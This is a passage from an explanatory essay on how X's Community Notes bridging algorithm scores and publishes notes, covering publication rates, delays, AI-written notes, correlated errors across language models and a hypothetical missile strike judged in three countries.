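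2. Contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
3. A program studies everyone's past ratings and places each contributor and each note on a single line. Contributors who rate notes alike end up close together. The program doesn't know anyone's politics, but the line largely matches left and right.
4. The program then tries to explain each rating with this formula: *predicted rating = overall average + this person's usual generosity + the note's helpfulness + (the person's position × the note's position)*. If a note's support comes only from one side, the last term explains it, and the helpfulness score stays low.
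5. X publishes the note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, its position is less than 0.5 from the middle of the line, and it passes some further checks.

X recalculates the scores every hour for two weeks and then locks the result. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), a published note can disappear before then as new ratings arrive. This works as a limited form of appeal, although new ratings can change the result without any new evidence.

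Two invented notes about the missile illustrate the formula. Each has 40 ratings, 36 of them "helpful", so a majority vote would treat them alike. The shared note has 20 raters from each camp, and 18 in each camp like it. The one-sided note has 36 raters who support the South, who all like it, and four who support the North, who all reject it. If people rate notes at 0.4 on average and the two camps sit at +1 and −1 on the line, the shared note scores 0.41 and X can publish it. The one-sided note scores only about 0.09.

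To avoid publishing notes based on too few ratings, the program also, in effect, adds about nine imaginary raters who find every note average. With 20 ratings in the same proportions, the shared note would score only 0.35 and stay hidden.

X replaced simple majority voting with this rule in March 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) links the change to a fall in polarisation within the system.

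### How many notes appear, and how fast

Between November 2025 and August 2026, contributors wrote 857,256 notes and X published 91,670 of them, or about 11%. The proportion had been falling since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). It also varies a good deal by subject. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 2.3 million notes that had at least five ratings by June 2026:

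| Subject of the note | Share published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| All notes | 10.85% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Notes work best on topics such as scams, where almost nobody defends the other side. The system is therefore weakest on many of the disputes where an arbiter would be most useful, though it works somewhat better on Ukraine than on immigration.

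It is also slow. The Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion on whether Meta should introduce its own version of the system abroad, cites two studies that found average delays of 26 and 65.7 hours. According to research that Laprevotte cites, notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. Professional fact-checkers are not necessarily faster. During the 2022 American midterm elections, the median fact-check came out four days after a false story first appeared.

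In an emergency, even a day is too long to wait for a Community Note. The Oversight Board describes an analysis of five prominent X accounts that spread false information during the 2024 riots after the Southport attack in England. At the height of the riots, the accounts shared 1,060 posts, and only one received a note.

Laprevotte suggests a way to publish more notes sooner. X would publish a note if the ratings behind it were at least as strong as those behind five notes it had already published. On past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, and the notes X did publish would typically have appeared 0.9 hours earlier. But it would make the system easier to manipulate. In simulations, five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, compared with 4.0% under the current rule.

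### Agreement is not the same as truth

The most serious objection to bridging is that people who usually disagree can approve a false note or reject a true one. A note that correctly blames the North for the missile needs support from people who favour the North. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper on participation across languages, reports the criticism that bridging favours topics users can agree on and may neglect verifiable but contentious claims. The Oversight Board worries more about the approval of false notes. Two large groups that disagree about most things may share a prejudice against a minority and approve a false note about it.

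Supporters can reply that the bar for publishing a note is deliberately high and that the notes which meet it are usually good. In one study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of the notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. A published note is therefore good evidence, but readers can conclude very little from the absence of one. They may still take it as a sign that a claim is accurate. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings look more accurate.

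Which disagreement the program measures also matters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions, predicted how people rate notes separately from left and right. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division over institutions, but 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and adding the second line to the program would not get them published under the current rule. But a note about the missile that relies on UN investigators could easily win over people on the left and right who trust the UN, but nobody who doesn't. Distrust of elites also divided Europeans over fact-checkers, often where left and right did not.

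In other countries the program may pick up a division that has little to do with the conflict, such as support for a particular football star. There may also be too few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found only about 2,500 notes in Hindi and 1,900 in Greek in their dataset of 2.3 million. The Oversight Board advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, and to leave out repressive countries at first. It also noted that people cannot appeal a note on their own post, although Meta was considering letting them request more ratings. In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta agreed to carry out part of the Board's recommendation on reporting how it chooses countries. It was still considering whether to expand.

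### AI as the author of the note

Since 2025, X has let AI systems write notes, while people still decide which ones to publish. AI has a more modest role here, since it only proposes an answer, which people on both sides must find convincing. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers improve speed and the yield of published notes.

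In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, which X marked as AI-written, and the researchers compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Contributors across the political spectrum rated the AI notes as more helpful on average, but on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated advantage was about 0.10 on the left and in the centre and only about 0.01 on the right. The reasons raters gave suggest they also found the AI notes less biased and better sourced.

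This is some of the best evidence that people with opposing politics can accept factual statements from an AI, because real users judged real posts. But X published only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. One likely reason is that X gave the AI a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18).

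### When one model answers for many countries

A widely used model can spread the same mistake across the world. Suppose twelve countries each have a fact-checker that gets 10% of claims wrong, and their mistakes are independent. At least one of the twelve will be wrong on 72% of claims, so anyone who compares them will find that they often disagree. The disagreement is confusing, but it shows people which claims to check again. All twelve will almost never be wrong at once. If one model with the same error rate answers for all twelve countries, it will get 10% of claims wrong in every country, with no disagreement to alert people to the mistakes.

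Real fact-checkers are less independent than this, because they rely on many of the same news agencies and official sources. No study appears to have measured how often fact-checkers in different countries make the same mistake. Still, they seem unlikely to share errors as completely as people who all use one model.

Using models from several companies helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Some of this overlap is natural, since certain wrong answers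 are more tempting than others and people probably choose them too.

Studies of forecasting support the same conclusion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions were correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. These figures slightly overstate the problem, because even good forecasters will all miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

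Models don't always agree. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only about half of the posts that both checked on X in 2025. The results on shared errors come from older models answering exam or forecasting questions, so they can't show how often current models would make the same mistake about a war.

Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks as correct the mistakes it would have made too. A second model would therefore be a poor judge of appeals against the first model's answers. It would be safer to send appeals to people, preferably from several countries, who can look at evidence the model did not use.

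### The missile strike in three countries

Nobody has tested the five designs against one another, so the table gives predictions based on evidence about fact-checkers and chatbots. The predictions are for three weeks after the strike, when investigators have matched the fragments to the North's missile. The high-trust country has taken no side in the war. In the polarised country, one main party sympathises with the North and the other with the South. The third group of readers live in the North, where the state controls the press.

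| Design | High-trust country | Polarised country | The North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with sources | Most people accept it | It changes some minds in both parties, but fewer among the North's sympathisers | It helps those who can reach a foreign model, while a local model probably clears the army |
| Competing interpretations | It explains motives well but may seem evasive about who fired | Each party may see its own account as confirmed | It can leave people thinking that nobody knows |
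| Declining to answer | People turn to news they trust | People turn to their own side's news | The state's account goes unchallenged |
| Declared standpoints | They add little | Many people choose the friendlier model | The state may allow only its own standpoint |
| Approval from both sides | It works if enough people rate notes in the local language | A note that blames the North may never appear | Critics may be afraid to rate notes |

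Readers in the high-trust country need the chatbot least. Many of them will have seen the investigators' findings on the public broadcaster. The chatbot can quote those findings, but if it declines to answer, these readers lose little because they have another source that most of them accept.

In the polarised country, a verdict with sources is probably the best choice. Americans who had read that ChatGPT favoured the other party still changed their minds considerably. A note that both parties had approved would be more credible than the chatbot's verdict, but it might take days to appear or never appear. Both can be used, since the chatbot can answer people who ask and the note can reach people who don't. The case for letting AI models answer such questions is therefore fairly strong, as long as people can challenge the answers and no single model's answer is treated as final.

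In the North, access to foreign models matters more than how a model presents its answers. If the government bans foreign models, people can be left with a local one that repeats the army's denial, either as a verdict or as one of several interpretations. Community notes could make things worse. Northerners who disagree about taxes or religion might all approve a false note that clears the army, and the note would seem more credible because opponents had agreed on it.

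People in the North who can still reach a foreign chatbot may well take its verdict for enemy propaganda, so it should show them the evidence before the conclusion, starting with photographs of the fragments and of the same type of missile in the North's own military parades. They can compare the pictures without much trust in the chatbot or the investigators.
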